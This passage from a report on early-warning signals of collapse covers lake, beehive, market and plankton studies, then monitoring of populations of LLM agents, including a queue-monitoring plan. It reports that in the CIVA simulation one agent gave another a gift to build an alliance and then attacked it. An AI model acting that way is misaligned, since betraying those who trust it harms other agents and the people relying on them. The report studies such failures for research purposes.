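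It is also hard to say what would have happened in Peter Lake if the team had not stopped adding nutrients. The comparison is with another lake, and Peter's own record is mixed. In 2014 it received the same daily load for 87 days, yet its chlorophyll stayed well below the level that earlier enrichments would have predicted. Pace and colleagues found the same for 2013 and noted that the water was unusually dark in both years, which probably limited the light available to the algae. But in 2015 the algae had grown about as much as the phosphorus added by the end of June would predict, so a large bloom was likely, though not certain, if the team had continued.

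The quick recovery is good news for managers, but it also means the lake had not crossed a tipping point with hysteresis, because it cleared as soon as the nutrients stopped. Batt and colleagues think the bloom resembles a different kind of transition, in which a steady state gives way to regular swings between algae and the animals that eat them. Theory predicts that recovery from small disturbances also slows before this kind of transition, so the indicators may still apply, but the experiment provides little evidence about lakes that stay turbid for decades.

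The experiment also did not compare the indicators with a simpler rule, such as stopping the fertiliser as soon as chlorophyll passed a fixed level. Algae were already increasing when the alarm came, so this rule might have led to action just as early, without rolling windows or autocorrelation.

### Repeating the test

*Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* (2018) covers six lake-years (one lake in one summer) of enrichment, five of which produced a bloom. The team tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of algal pigments and dissolved oxygen. After each new measurement, a method called quickest detection compared these statistics with those from the reference lake and raised an alarm once they had clearly diverged.

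In every case, at least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked, with a lead of 1 to 57 days. A manager who sees an alarm therefore doesn't know whether there is enough time to change what happens upstream or barely enough to put up a sign at the beach. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report that larger blooms set off more warnings, which could help to separate serious alarms from minor ones.

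However, "at least one indicator" is an easy standard to meet, because each extra indicator adds another chance of a false alarm. The European rule that grades a lake by its worst element has the same problem. The indicators are useful only to the extent that they go off more often in lakes heading for a bloom than in lakes that are not.

That comparison comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers fertilised a lake once more and got a large bloom, then a crash and a smaller bloom. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combines these data with data from earlier years, some with added nutrients and some without. Alarms from the standard deviation were between 2.5 and 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was on its way to a bloom as when it wasn't. Alarms from autocorrelation were no more frequent on the way to a bloom than at other times, for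 any of the variables measured.

Suppose a lake is approaching a bloom on one day in ten. If alarms are five times as frequent on those days as on other days, an alarm is right about 36 per cent of the time. At the best ratio, 8.3, it is right about 48 per cent of the time. An alarm this reliable could justify taking an extra water sample, but probably not closing a reservoir.

The failure of autocorrelation is a bigger problem for the theory than for the practice. If recovery had slowed, *α* should have risen and increased the variance. A rise in the standard deviation alone suggests another cause, most obviously that populations of algae tend to fluctuate in proportion to their size. If chlorophyll doubles from 5 to 10 micrograms per litre and always varies by 20 per cent, its standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 while recovery stays the same. On the original scale of measurement, the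 indicator may therefore partly detect that a bloom has begun. Taking logarithms or dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this effect. In the bass experiment, Carpenter and colleagues divided by the mean and still found higher variability in Peter, so proportional fluctuation doesn't explain every case.

Researchers have also looked for spatial warning signs, on the theory that a lake near a transition becomes patchier and neighbouring patches become more alike. The results conflict. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found both signs in an enriched lake before a bloom and no change in the unenriched lake. In *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, the spatial measures gave little or no warning. They varied a lot from one survey to the next, and the two lakes' values overlapped.

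### Why these were favourable tests

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly compared with the life cycle of its plankton, and sampled it often. They also knew what was changing the lake and in which direction, so they knew which summers to watch and could interpret any rise in variance as a sign of that change. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the approach may not be practical for every ecosystem.

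The experiment relied heavily on Paul, the reference lake. A hot week or a storm disturbs both Peter and Paul, so a rise in the indicators in both lakes would point to the weather. Without Paul, the team would have had to compare Peter with a simulated lake, and the result would have depended on how well the simulation modelled an undisturbed lake. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, also stresses the value of reference lakes and prior knowledge. Researchers had studied Peter since the 1980s, and few lakes have such a similar neighbour, especially one that shares the same water.

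The researchers' last advantage was that they were adding the nutrients themselves and could stop on the day of the alarm. If the phosphorus comes from a hundred farms, people must first negotiate a reduction, and the soil keeps releasing phosphorus after they agree. A two-week warning is useful only to someone who can act within two weeks. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* therefore recommends keeping excess nutrients out of lakes as the safer policy.

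## How early-warning indicators perform outside planned experiments

A reservoir or fishery manager usually has no reference lake, doesn't know whether a collapse is coming, and has only a monitoring record that began decades ago for another purpose. Variance and autocorrelation have performed poorly on such records, although some of the tests used them to predict events that the theory doesn't cover.

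### Tests on long-term records

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, examined 126 abundance records from British lakes and the North Sea. The records covered 55 kinds of organism, from algae to seabirds, and averaged 39 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each record and marked the turning points, where the trend changed significantly, for example from rising to flat. They then marked the dates when variance or autocorrelation significantly started or stopped rising. They counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

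For variance, the researchers found 16 correct warnings, about 90 warnings with no turning point and about 64 turning points with no warning. So roughly 15 per cent of the warnings were correct, and 20 per cent of the turning points had a warning. The figures for autocorrelation are 21 and 24 per cent. When the researchers compared the dates with randomly placed turning points, only two of 35 records showed a significant link, about as many as chance would produce.

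However, a turning point can be a mild event. A seabird colony reaches one when it stops growing, even if it is as stable as before. Burthe and colleagues reply that models also predict warnings before some smooth, reversible transitions, but not every turning point is a transition of that kind.

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (2016), Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues chose five lakes where ecologists already believed a critical transition had occurred, including Lake Veluwe and Lake Washington. They took 16 records that each ended in an abrupt change and computed four indicators: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are), and the ratio of slow fluctuations to fast ones.

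In 14 of the 16 records, at least one of the four indicators moved in the predicted direction. Coin tosses would be expected to produce this in 15. Of all 64 trends, 36 went in the predicted direction, compared with 32 expected from coin tosses. Only three trends stood out in more than half of their comparisons with simulated data that had no transition. For Lake Veluwe, and for the cyanobacteria in Lake Washington, all four indicators moved in the wrong direction.

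O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used a stricter definition of a transition and included a comparison group. They looked for plankton communities that showed an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to a small environmental change, two clusters of values and signs of hysteresis. Across nine lakes, only four communities showed all of these. They then tested the indicators on 44 time series with a critical transition and 242 without one.

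The researchers prepared the data in whichever way gave the indicators the best results on the series with transitions. Even so, the usual method, a rolling window on a single series, classified only 29 per cent of yearly series correctly. The best method, which pooled several series and added new data as they arrived, was right for 59 per cent of monthly and 71 per cent of yearly data. The uncertainty range for the yearly figure is 47 to 87 per cent, so even this method may be no better than guessing.

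### Ten beehives

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2018 experiment with ten beehives in northern Italy. Five colonies had heavy *Varroa* mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

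The researchers compared indicators using a score called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive shows a stronger warning trend than a randomly chosen surviving one. An indicator that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Warning trend | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
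| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Mean temperature did best, but with five hives in each group, even a useless indicator would typically score about 0.19 above or below 0.5, so the experiment can't rank the indicators. It does show why a comparison group matters. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the dying hives, and someone who had watched only those hives would have reported a successful warning.

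The theory applies to bees, at least in models. In the three models that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, a colony shrinks towards zero as more foragers die, and it recovers more slowly from disturbances as it shrinks. But in simulated one-year records, neither indicator gave a lasting significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. A signal did emerge in much longer records, but it took about 1,600 days, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

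### Seven market crashes

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied seven crashes between 2022 and 2025 in bitcoin perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let traders bet with borrowed money. When the price falls, the exchange forcibly sells the positions of traders whose collateral has become too small, and these sales push the price down further in a reinforcing feedback loop. On October 10, 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way.

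Across the seven crashes Garcia Seuma studied, no variable gave a consistent signal. For each crash and variable, Garcia Seuma tried 39 combinations of settings for removing the trend and choosing the window. Before the October 2025 crash, autocorrelation rose significantly in order flow (the balance of buy and sell orders) under 29 of the 39 combinations, but in price under only 4. Before the August 2024 crash, it rose significantly in order flow under only 1 combination and in price under 28.

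Price variance rose before nearly every crash, but it also often rises when no crash follows. The only consistent pattern was a fall in the variance of order flow before all six crashes with data, the opposite of what the textbook predicts. Garcia Seuma compared these falls with 300 moments in ordinary markets and found that the six together were very unlikely to be due to chance, though two of them were unremarkable individually.

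The autocorrelation results need more caution. Overlapping windows make ordinary trends look significant. Garcia Seuma ran the comparison with ordinary markets only for order flow, so it is unclear how often price autocorrelation rises in a quiet week.

### Why indicators miss a collapse

Prices showed a warning signal before five of the seven crashes. The other two followed unscheduled news about tariffs, and traders reacted within minutes, so there was no slow approach to the crash to detect. Garcia Seuma stresses that this explanation is based on the same seven crashes and still needs testing on new ones.

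Random shocks can also push a system into another state without warning, as *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) points out, and no measure of recovery could predict such a shift.

Another cause is measuring the wrong thing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, consider a measurement that mixes a part that is losing stability with a part that keeps fluctuating as before. The variance of the measurement is the sum of what each part contributes. Suppose the first part contributes 1 at the start and the second contributes 9. Three-quarters of the way to the tipping point, the first contribution has doubled, but the total has risen only from 10 to 11. When the total doubles, with the first part contributing 11, the system has covered more than 99 per cent of the distance, so a lack of warning is poor evidence of safety.

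Hive temperature may be a mixture of this kind. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, and in several hives the temperature stayed steady while the colony shrank. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the field, says that little is known about how to choose a better variable in advance.

Noise can also hide the signal if the shocks come in spells, as weather and market news do. Engineers call such noise "red" because slow fluctuations dominate it. A system might retain 37 per cent of a disturbance from one day to the next, and later, nearer its tipping point, 61 per cent. With independent shocks, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61. If the shocks stay correlated for about ten days, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula gives a rise from 0.96 to only 0.98. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly red noise in all the hives.

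Sparse sampling causes the opposite problem, because autocorrelation starts too low. Gsell and colleagues had fortnightly or monthly data on algae that reproduce within days. A daily autocorrelation of 0.9 falls to 0.04 between monthly readings, so even a serious loss of resilience would hardly show. More frequent readings help only if the record is long enough to contain many recoveries, as the simulated bee colonies show.

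### False alarms and rare collapses

The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) describes a similar mistake in ecology. Researchers select records that end in a collapse, find that an indicator rose beforehand, and infer that a rise means a collapse is coming.

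Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could change state purely by chance and examined only the runs in which they did. Common early-warning indicators gave an unusually high number of false positives in these runs. A system that changes state by chance has usually just had a series of shocks in one direction, which looks much like the slow recovery the indicators are meant to detect.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a lake whose sediments record years of swings between clear and turbid conditions before it turned turbid. They call the swings a robust warning. But a single case like this can't show how many other lakes swing the same way and stay clear. Gsell and colleagues acknowledge that they also had no comparable lakes without a transition.

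Even a good indicator gives mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of periods precede a collapse, and an indicator gives an alarm in 80 per cent of those periods and in 10 per cent of all others. Out of 1,000 periods, 10 precede a collapse and 8 of them produce an alarm. The other 990 produce 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, about 7 per cent, are true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 10 to about 0.8 per cent.

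Acting on every such alarm is still worthwhile if the precaution reliably prevents the collapse and costs less than about a thirteenth of what the collapse would. Shutting down a market probably costs too much, but opening a hive to look for mites may well be cheap enough. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could help beekeepers.

### Combining indicators and training classifiers

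One possible improvement is to use two indicators together. The table takes two indicators with the error rates above and assumes that they err independently:

| Rule for an alarm | Collapses caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Either of two | 9.6 | 188 | 5% |
| Both of two | 6.4 | 10 | 39% |

Requiring two indicators to agree before raising an alarm greatly reduces false alarms, but indicators computed from the same record share its noise. If their false alarms always coincide, the second indicator adds nothing. Requiring agreement also means missing more real transitions. In the lakes Gsell and colleagues studied, autocorrelation and standard deviation both rose before only 5 of 16 transitions, compared with the 4 expected by chance if each were independently as likely to rise as not.

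In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems to give early warning of tipping points, reasoning that very different systems behave alike near them. It outperformed variance and autocorrelation on simulations and on several real records. O'Brien and colleagues object that developers have mostly tested such tools on simulations and hand-picked transitions, so they tested a later classifier, EWSNet, on their lake data.

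On monthly data, one version of EWSNet recognised 92 per cent of the series with a transition but gave a false alarm for 80 per cent of those without one. A version trained on rescaled data recognised only 12 per cent of the series with a transition. O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in the first version if missing a collapse is worse than acting needlessly. But where 1 per cent of periods precede a collapse, an alarm from that version raises the probability of collapse to only 1.15 per cent, so a manager who always took precautions would do about as well as one who relied on it.

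EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting it to each system, which O'Brien and colleagues deliberately didn't do, so this wasn't a full test of the method. They point out that the adjustment requires a model of the lake, which might be more informative than the classifier. Masuda's curve-fitting method produces few false alarms in simulations, even with red noise, but the older indicators also worked well in simulations.

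Marten Scheffer, who did much to establish the field, told Resource (2017), Wageningen University's magazine, that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part. He said that he and his colleagues now speak of "indicators of resilience". O'Brien and colleagues also favour measuring stability directly. This is a more defensible aim than predicting collapse, since operators want to know when a system has become fragile whether or not it collapses. But it is harder to check whether such a measurement is right, because a system can lose resilience and survive.

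### Watching the individuals

In *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier signs in the organisms themselves. They kept *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that reproduces about once a day, in 30 small containers. Ten received more copper sulphate every day for ten days, ten received five predatory flatworms each, and ten served as controls. A camera on a robotic arm filmed each container every three hours, and software measured the cells' number, length and swimming speed.

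Under pollution, average speed fell clearly below that of the controls after 73 hours, and average length after 91. The variation in abundance relative to its mean then rose 26 hours before the collapse. Abundance itself diverged from the controls after 111 hours and fell below a tenth of its earlier level after about 121. Speed therefore gave about two days' notice, roughly twice as much as the best abundance indicator. In a second analysis, speed and length also changed before abundance, but it was unclear which of the two changed first.

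The flatworms produced no such sequence. They began eating the population at once, and neither speed nor length showed a clear trend.

Cerini and colleagues call measurements of individuals crucial for forecasting declines. Their experiment supports the claim that such measurements can give earlier warning, but it provides little evidence about false alarms. All ten polluted populations collapsed, so the experiment can't show whether a milder dose would have slowed the cells just as much without killing the population. They also excluded two populations that survived the flatworms, which makes sense for timing a collapse but removes the cases that could have revealed a false alarm.

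This is relevant to harm that people say is visible only at the collective level. The copper poisoned each *Paramecium* cell, and a close examination of one cell might have found the damage, so *Paramecium* isn't an example of such harm. In a collective-level pathology every agent meets its standard, but its record can still change. In the first minute of the two surges described earlier, the service refused 24 per cent of requests in the smaller surge and 33 per cent in the larger. An agent that sent seven requests couldn't tell these rates apart, but averaging over a thousand agents would show the difference.

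Cerini and colleagues also relied on averages, because their software couldn't track a cell from one video to the next. An investigator who pools an ordinary quantity across all transcripts, such as the share of refused requests, may therefore detect an approaching problem even if a reviewer finds no fault in any single transcript.

This works only if the shared state affects what happens to each agent before the collapse. In the energy reserve, four agents that each kept drawing 2.75 kWh a night would have received the full amount until the reserve could no longer cover their requests, so their individual records would have shown no change until then. But the reserve itself would have fallen from the first round, and an operator could have read its level without calculating any variance.

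## Measuring the condition of AI agent populations

The most direct way to judge a population's condition is to measure what its agents share. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' reserve gap, for example, measures the energy left in a reserve. But many shared states can't be measured directly, and an operator can't tell from a level alone how large a shock the system could survive. Researchers have therefore also measured how alike the agents' choices are, who communicates with whom, how unequally resources are spread, and how fast a population recovers from a disturbance.

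### A community that can die out

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several of these measures on one simulated community called CIVA. It starts with 25 residents, each run by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A resident must consume about one unit of resources a day or leave the simulation for good. Residents earn resources in three factories, which together produce at most 25 units a day. A factory reaches half its maximum output with six workers and 86 per cent with twelve. The workers share the output equally, so each extra worker leaves slightly less for the others. Residents can also send messages, give resources away, attack each other, merge factories and add new residents.

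The direct measure here is survival, the average population over the whole run divided by the starting population. A community that keeps all 25 residents for half the run and then loses them at once scores 0.5. A community that shrinks steadily from 25 to none also scores 0.5, so the score can't distinguish a collapse from a slow decline.

The researchers used the prompt to strengthen or remove the agents' values one at a time, choosing from a standard psychological list of ten. Removing benevolence from every agent made the population collapse quickly, and strengthening it made the community stable. Emphasising power kept the population low. Removing tradition made the population boom briefly and then level off.

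These agents would fail most standards for individual agents. In one run without benevolence, an agent gave another a gift to strengthen their alliance and later attacked it with the message "Sorry, it's just business." CIVA is therefore not an example of collective-level pathology. It is still a useful test of the instruments, because the researchers knew which communities they had damaged.

### Similar choices

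Agents that all make the same choice can overload whatever they choose, so an operator might want to track how widely their choices are spread. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this spread in a pre-registered experiment, with the predictions and the rules for judging them made public before the runs began.

Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Rewards rose towards position 12, while a separate bonus drew agents to position 0, where Qian wanted them. Agents also earned a small reward for staying close to others. Random choices would have given a variance in position of 21.25. The variance never exceeded 4.85 in 72 runs, and it was practically zero in at least half of those runs.

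The agents bunched together whether they went to the intended position or the other one. A low spread is a reason to worry that one mistake will affect every agent at once, but it doesn't show whether they are making a mistake.

The experiment also suggests that the conditions of a run don't always determine where the agents end up. When the bonus was clearly larger than the best reward elsewhere, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round. When the bonus was 6 and the best reward 8.4, seven of eight runs ended at or near the reward peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0. Those eight runs had identical conditions, so a forecast based on them could at best have given the probability of each outcome.

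Near such a boundary, small changes in incentives may have no effect or may move the whole population. In a comparison that Qian labels exploratory, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 left the agents near the reward peak. Cutting the best reward from 8.4 to 2.4 moved every agent to position 0 in all eight runs.

Qian did not test any early-warning indicator. Variance and autocorrelation would have revealed little anyway, because a population that never moves has zero variance and undefined autocorrelation. An operator would have to disturb such a population, for instance by moving three agents and watching whether they return. Agents in ordinary use may fluctuate more than these did, since the game had only a few obviously good positions.

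### Networks and inequality

Zhang and colleagues gave each CIVA community four further scores:

- Cooperation compares acts of cooperation with acts of betrayal. It is 1 if there are no betrayals and 0 if there is nothing else.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it is 1 if everyone holds the same amount.
- Connection is the share of living residents in the largest group whose members can all reach each other by message, directly or through others.
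- Productivity is the average output per resident.

Strengthening power lowered cooperation from 0.9 to 0.7 and connection from 0.95 to 0.80, as one might expect in a community that was doing badly. But productivity rose, probably because fewer residents were sharing the same factories. If so, the score improved because other residents had died. Ecologists have the same problem when they measure a lake's health by its activity.

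The scores are a poorer guide to the effects of tradition. Strengthening tradition raised cooperation from 0.9 to 1.0 and equality from 0.5 to 0.7, but slightly reduced population growth. Someone who saw only the cooperation and equality scores would have expected the community to thrive.

The cooperation score also depends on another model, GPT-5, which read the logs and counted the acts. The researchers checked 30 of its readings by hand and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

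Inequality is particularly hard to interpret. Qian ran a betting market with three Claude agents, one with a perfect sensor and two with sensors that were sometimes wrong. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs, as the theory of such markets predicts. Two agents with identical information also ended with very different amounts of money in two of the four usable runs, because they tended to bet everything and a single unlucky bet ruined one of them permanently. A rise in inequality can therefore come from better information or from luck, so an investigator needs other evidence before calling it a fault.

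### Recovery and the distance to collapse

To find out how much CIVA could withstand, Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents. For each population size, they estimated the average change in population by the next day. The estimated change is zero at a stable size, to which the community returns, and at a smaller size, below which it tends to die out. The difference between these sizes is the number of residents the community can lose and still recover.

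This gap measures the size of the largest survivable shock, which falls to zero at the tipping point. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the distance to that point, although the two are not strictly the same.

They also computed the lag-1 autocorrelation of the daily population, which should be higher if recovery is slower. In the altered communities below, each resident had a 50 per cent chance of having the value removed:

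| Community | Residents it can lose | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| Unaltered | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The unaltered community could recover from losing 18 residents, while the one without benevolence was in danger after losing six. Surprisingly, removing power and strengthening it both did harm. In the logs, residents without it enforced equality so strictly that nobody had much reason to expand.

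The four communities rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But both columns come from the same set of runs, so they aren't two independent findings.

Zhang and colleagues found higher autocorrelation in the more fragile kinds of community, but they computed it only from runs that did not collapse. Their experiment therefore can't show whether autocorrelation predicts collapse or only accompanies decline. To test whether it gives a warning, they would have to weaken a community gradually, track autocorrelation within each run, and check how often it also rises in communities that nobody has weakened.

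The figures also may not measure recovery. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average population but not the trend, and a trend can raise autocorrelation by itself. The figures also don't fit the simplest model of slow recovery. Under that model, a correlation of 0.958 between neighbouring days implies a correlation of about 0.7 at a gap of eight to ten days, but in the community without tradition the correlation was already negative at that gap. Something other than gradual recovery, perhaps a cycle or a trend, must be affecting these numbers.

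A population can also fail by swinging too far. Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, models two agents that try to coordinate without seeing each other. Let *d* be the gap between their actions and *S* the stress that past gaps have left in their shared environment. In each step,

*S*(*t*+1) = (1 − *γ*)*S*(*t*) + *βd*(*t*)

*d*(*t*+1) = *d*(*t*) − 4*ηβS*(*t*).

Here *β* is the strength of the coupling between agents and environment, *η* is how strongly the agents react, and *γ* is the share of the stress that fades in each step. The agents keep reacting to old stress after the gap has closed, so they overshoot. The swings die out if 4*ηβ*² is less than *γ*, but if it is greater, they grow and coordination fails.

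Grassi derives three signs that should precede the failure: slower recovery, higher variance and an autocorrelation approaching 1. The table shows their values for *γ* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.01, which put the threshold at a coupling of about 1.58. The calculation assumes that random shocks of variance 1 hit the gap in every step.

| Coupling *β* | Steps until a disturbance shrinks to 37% | Variance of the gap | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
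| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 21 | 11 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 199 | 52 | 0.95 |

Recovery slows and variance rises, but mostly close to the threshold. Autocorrelation hardly changes, contrary to Grassi's general claim. Near the threshold, an oscillating system's lag-1 autocorrelation depends on how much of a cycle it completes in one step, and at these settings it is 0.95. An operator who expects agents to overreact should therefore measure recovery time or variance.

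Grassi studies the model only in theory and simulation, and leaves tests on real agents' logs to future work. So none of these three studies has followed an indicator up to the collapse of a population of AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues came closer to a forecast for groups that choose between two opinions, because they could calculate the boundary from individual agents' answers.

### Which past to compare with

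Most of these measures are useful only when compared with an earlier period, and the choice of period can determine the result. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that learn from each other about a changing environment. A baseline fixed to an early period repeatedly triggered alarms about ordinary learning. A baseline that moved with the agents avoided those alarms, but it can also hide a slow deterioration by shifting with it.

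An alarm that uses a moving baseline can miss a steady rise. Suppose it goes off when today's value is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous 28 days. If the value rises by the same amount every day, today's value is always 14.5 days' growth above that average. But the rise also spreads out the 28 earlier values, giving them a standard deviation of about 8.2 days' growth. Today's value is therefore always about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the alarm never goes off, however steep the rise.

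Fisheries scientists call this problem the shifting baseline. The biologist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and to measure losses from there, so a long decline can look like a series of small ones. A survey of fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, published in 2005, found the same pattern. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

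For AI agents, a generation may last only as long as a model version. An operator who resets the baseline at each upgrade could accept ten small declines in a year without ever seeing a large one. Unlike the fisheries scientists, the operator can keep complete logs from launch and compare the population's current condition with its condition last month and at launch. If the shared system has a physical limit, such as the number of requests it can answer, that limit is a better reference than any past period.

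### Who could see enough

In the request example, suppose one company runs 300 of the 1,000 agents. In the first minute, its agents send 3,000 requests and receive about 1,200 refusals. If the service refuses requests at random, the company can use this sample to estimate the overall refusal rate to within two percentage points. It can detect the overload, but it can't tell whether the other agents are sending more requests or the service has lost capacity.

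The owner of a service can tell whether agents are overloading it, because the owner sees every request, the service's capacity and the backlog. The owner doesn't see what the agents were asked to do, or whether those it has refused are now overloading a competitor. Nobody can see all the agents and services at once. Tools for monitoring agents mostly run inside one organisation's systems.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Australian government commissioned and published in August, calls this the "population-scale monitoring gap". It describes possible controls without recommending a policy. Where several organisations use a marketplace with agreed rules, the rules could require them to report incidents to one another. The marketplace could also combine data from all participants to look for patterns that none of them can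 see alone.

One such pattern would be many shopping agents switching suppliers together. In the report's example, a seller cuts its price slightly and many agents move to it. The seller responds to the demand by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, and so on. Reid and colleagues suggest that the marketplace detect such movements and slow or pause trading, as stock exchanges do. They also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction.

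The Flash Crash gives some support for pauses, as prices recovered just after a five-second halt. However, Qian's results suggest that close agreement between agents is normal, so an alarm based on similarity alone could go off constantly. It would be better to sound it when similar choices also put the shared state at risk. Delays give people time to intervene, but agents' decisions then take effect after conditions have changed. This can enlarge the swings, as lingering stress does in Grassi's model.

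Reid and colleagues point out that no central party on the open internet can require anyone to share data or join a pause. A shared system with one owner is therefore the most practical place to start.

### A monitoring plan for one queue

The overloaded service, in the version where a refusal takes half as much work as an answer, is such a system. Its owner could monitor it as follows:

| Element | Choice |
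| --- | --- |
| Variable | Refused requests waiting to return, and new requests, both counted every minute |
| Reference | At most 500 waiting requests counts as good. The danger line is 12,000 minus twice the number of new requests a minute |
| Window | One minute for the waiting requests. For growth in demand, the four weeks after launch |
| Alarm | Waiting requests pass half the danger line, or the day's peak of new requests is more than three standard deviations above the launch average |
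| Response | For waiting requests, the service holds retries back and readmits them as capacity allows. For growth in demand, engineers decide whether to add capacity or limit use |

The danger line follows from the earlier arithmetic. Arrivals are the new requests plus the waiting ones, and the service fails if they exceed 12,000 minus the new requests. With 5,000 new requests a minute, it fails if arrivals exceed 7,000, so the danger line is 2,000 waiting requests. A real owner wouldn't know in advance how much work a refusal takes, and would have to find the line by overloading a copy of the service. They would have to repeat the test whenever the software or the agents' retry rule changed.

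The larger of the two surges described at the beginning left 2,400 requests waiting after one minute, which is past the danger line and well past the alarm at 1,000. The service now signals agents to hold their retries and lets 1,000 back in each minute. With the 5,000 new requests, that makes 6,000 a minute, which the service can answer. The backlog is gone after three minutes, without any agent having to postpone new work.

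If some agents ignore the instruction, the owner can cut new requests to 4,000 a minute, but this works only while fewer than 4,000 are waiting. Without any response, 3,600 requests would be waiting after the third minute and 5,200 after the fourth. Nobody could telephone hundreds of companies in that time, so the owner has to agree on the response with them beforehand and automate it.

The smaller surge, which left 1,600 requests waiting, would also set off the alarm, even though the service would have recovered on its own. Holding the retries after this false alarm does no harm and clears the backlog a minute sooner, so the owner can use a sensitive alarm.

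The second alarm detects slow growth. Suppose the daily peak averaged 4,600 new requests a minute in the four weeks after launch, with a standard deviation of 100. The limit is then 4,900. If daily peaks were independent and followed a bell curve, they would exceed it by chance about once in two years. If the peak rises by 20 requests a minute each day, it reaches the limit after about 15 days and the service's full capacity after 70, which leaves almost eight weeks to act. A moving 28-day baseline would miss this growth.

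The growth may be welcome, for instance because the service has attracted more customers. If the owner adds capacity, they can start a new reference period, but they should keep the old average on the chart with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise the owner's successors, like the fisheries scientists, will treat the level they inherited as normal.

The plan leaves out variance and autocorrelation because the owner can measure the danger directly. Recovery time could still be useful, since real queues tend to clear more slowly as they approach capacity. Once a week, the owner could hold back 200 requests, release them together and time the queue's return to normal. Before relying on any of these alarms, the owner should run them on old logs, including those from uneventful months, and count the false alarms.

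## Turning a collective limit into limits for individual agents

If a thousand agents send 10,000 requests a minute to a service that can answer only 6,000, the total has to fall by 4,000. That total doesn't determine what each agent should do, because any one agent could stop sending or change nothing, as long as the others make up the difference. Once somebody divides the 6,000 requests equally, so that each agent may send six a minute, an operator knows what to change, and a reviewer can check whether an agent complies from its record alone. US water law has required this kind of division for polluted lakes and rivers since 1972.

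### A pollution budget

When ordinary permits fail to bring a water body up to its criteria, the Clean Water Act requires a total maximum daily load. This is the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the criteria. The state then divides it:

total maximum daily load = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety.

Wasteload allocations go to point sources, such as sewage plants and factories, which discharge through a pipe. Load allocations cover diffuse sources, such as runoff from fields, along with whatever reaches the water naturally. The margin of safety allows for uncertainty about how the water will respond. A state may also set aside a share for future growth.

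Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day, runoff brings 60, and the state keeps 10 as a margin. That leaves 30 for the sewage plants. If they now discharge 45, they have to cut by a third, unless the state assumes that runoff will fall to 45.

That assumption is tempting because the two kinds of allocation have different legal force. A plant's permit has to be consistent with its allocation, but runoff from a field needs no federal permit. To reduce runoff, the state can pay farmers or pass its own laws.

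### The Maumee River

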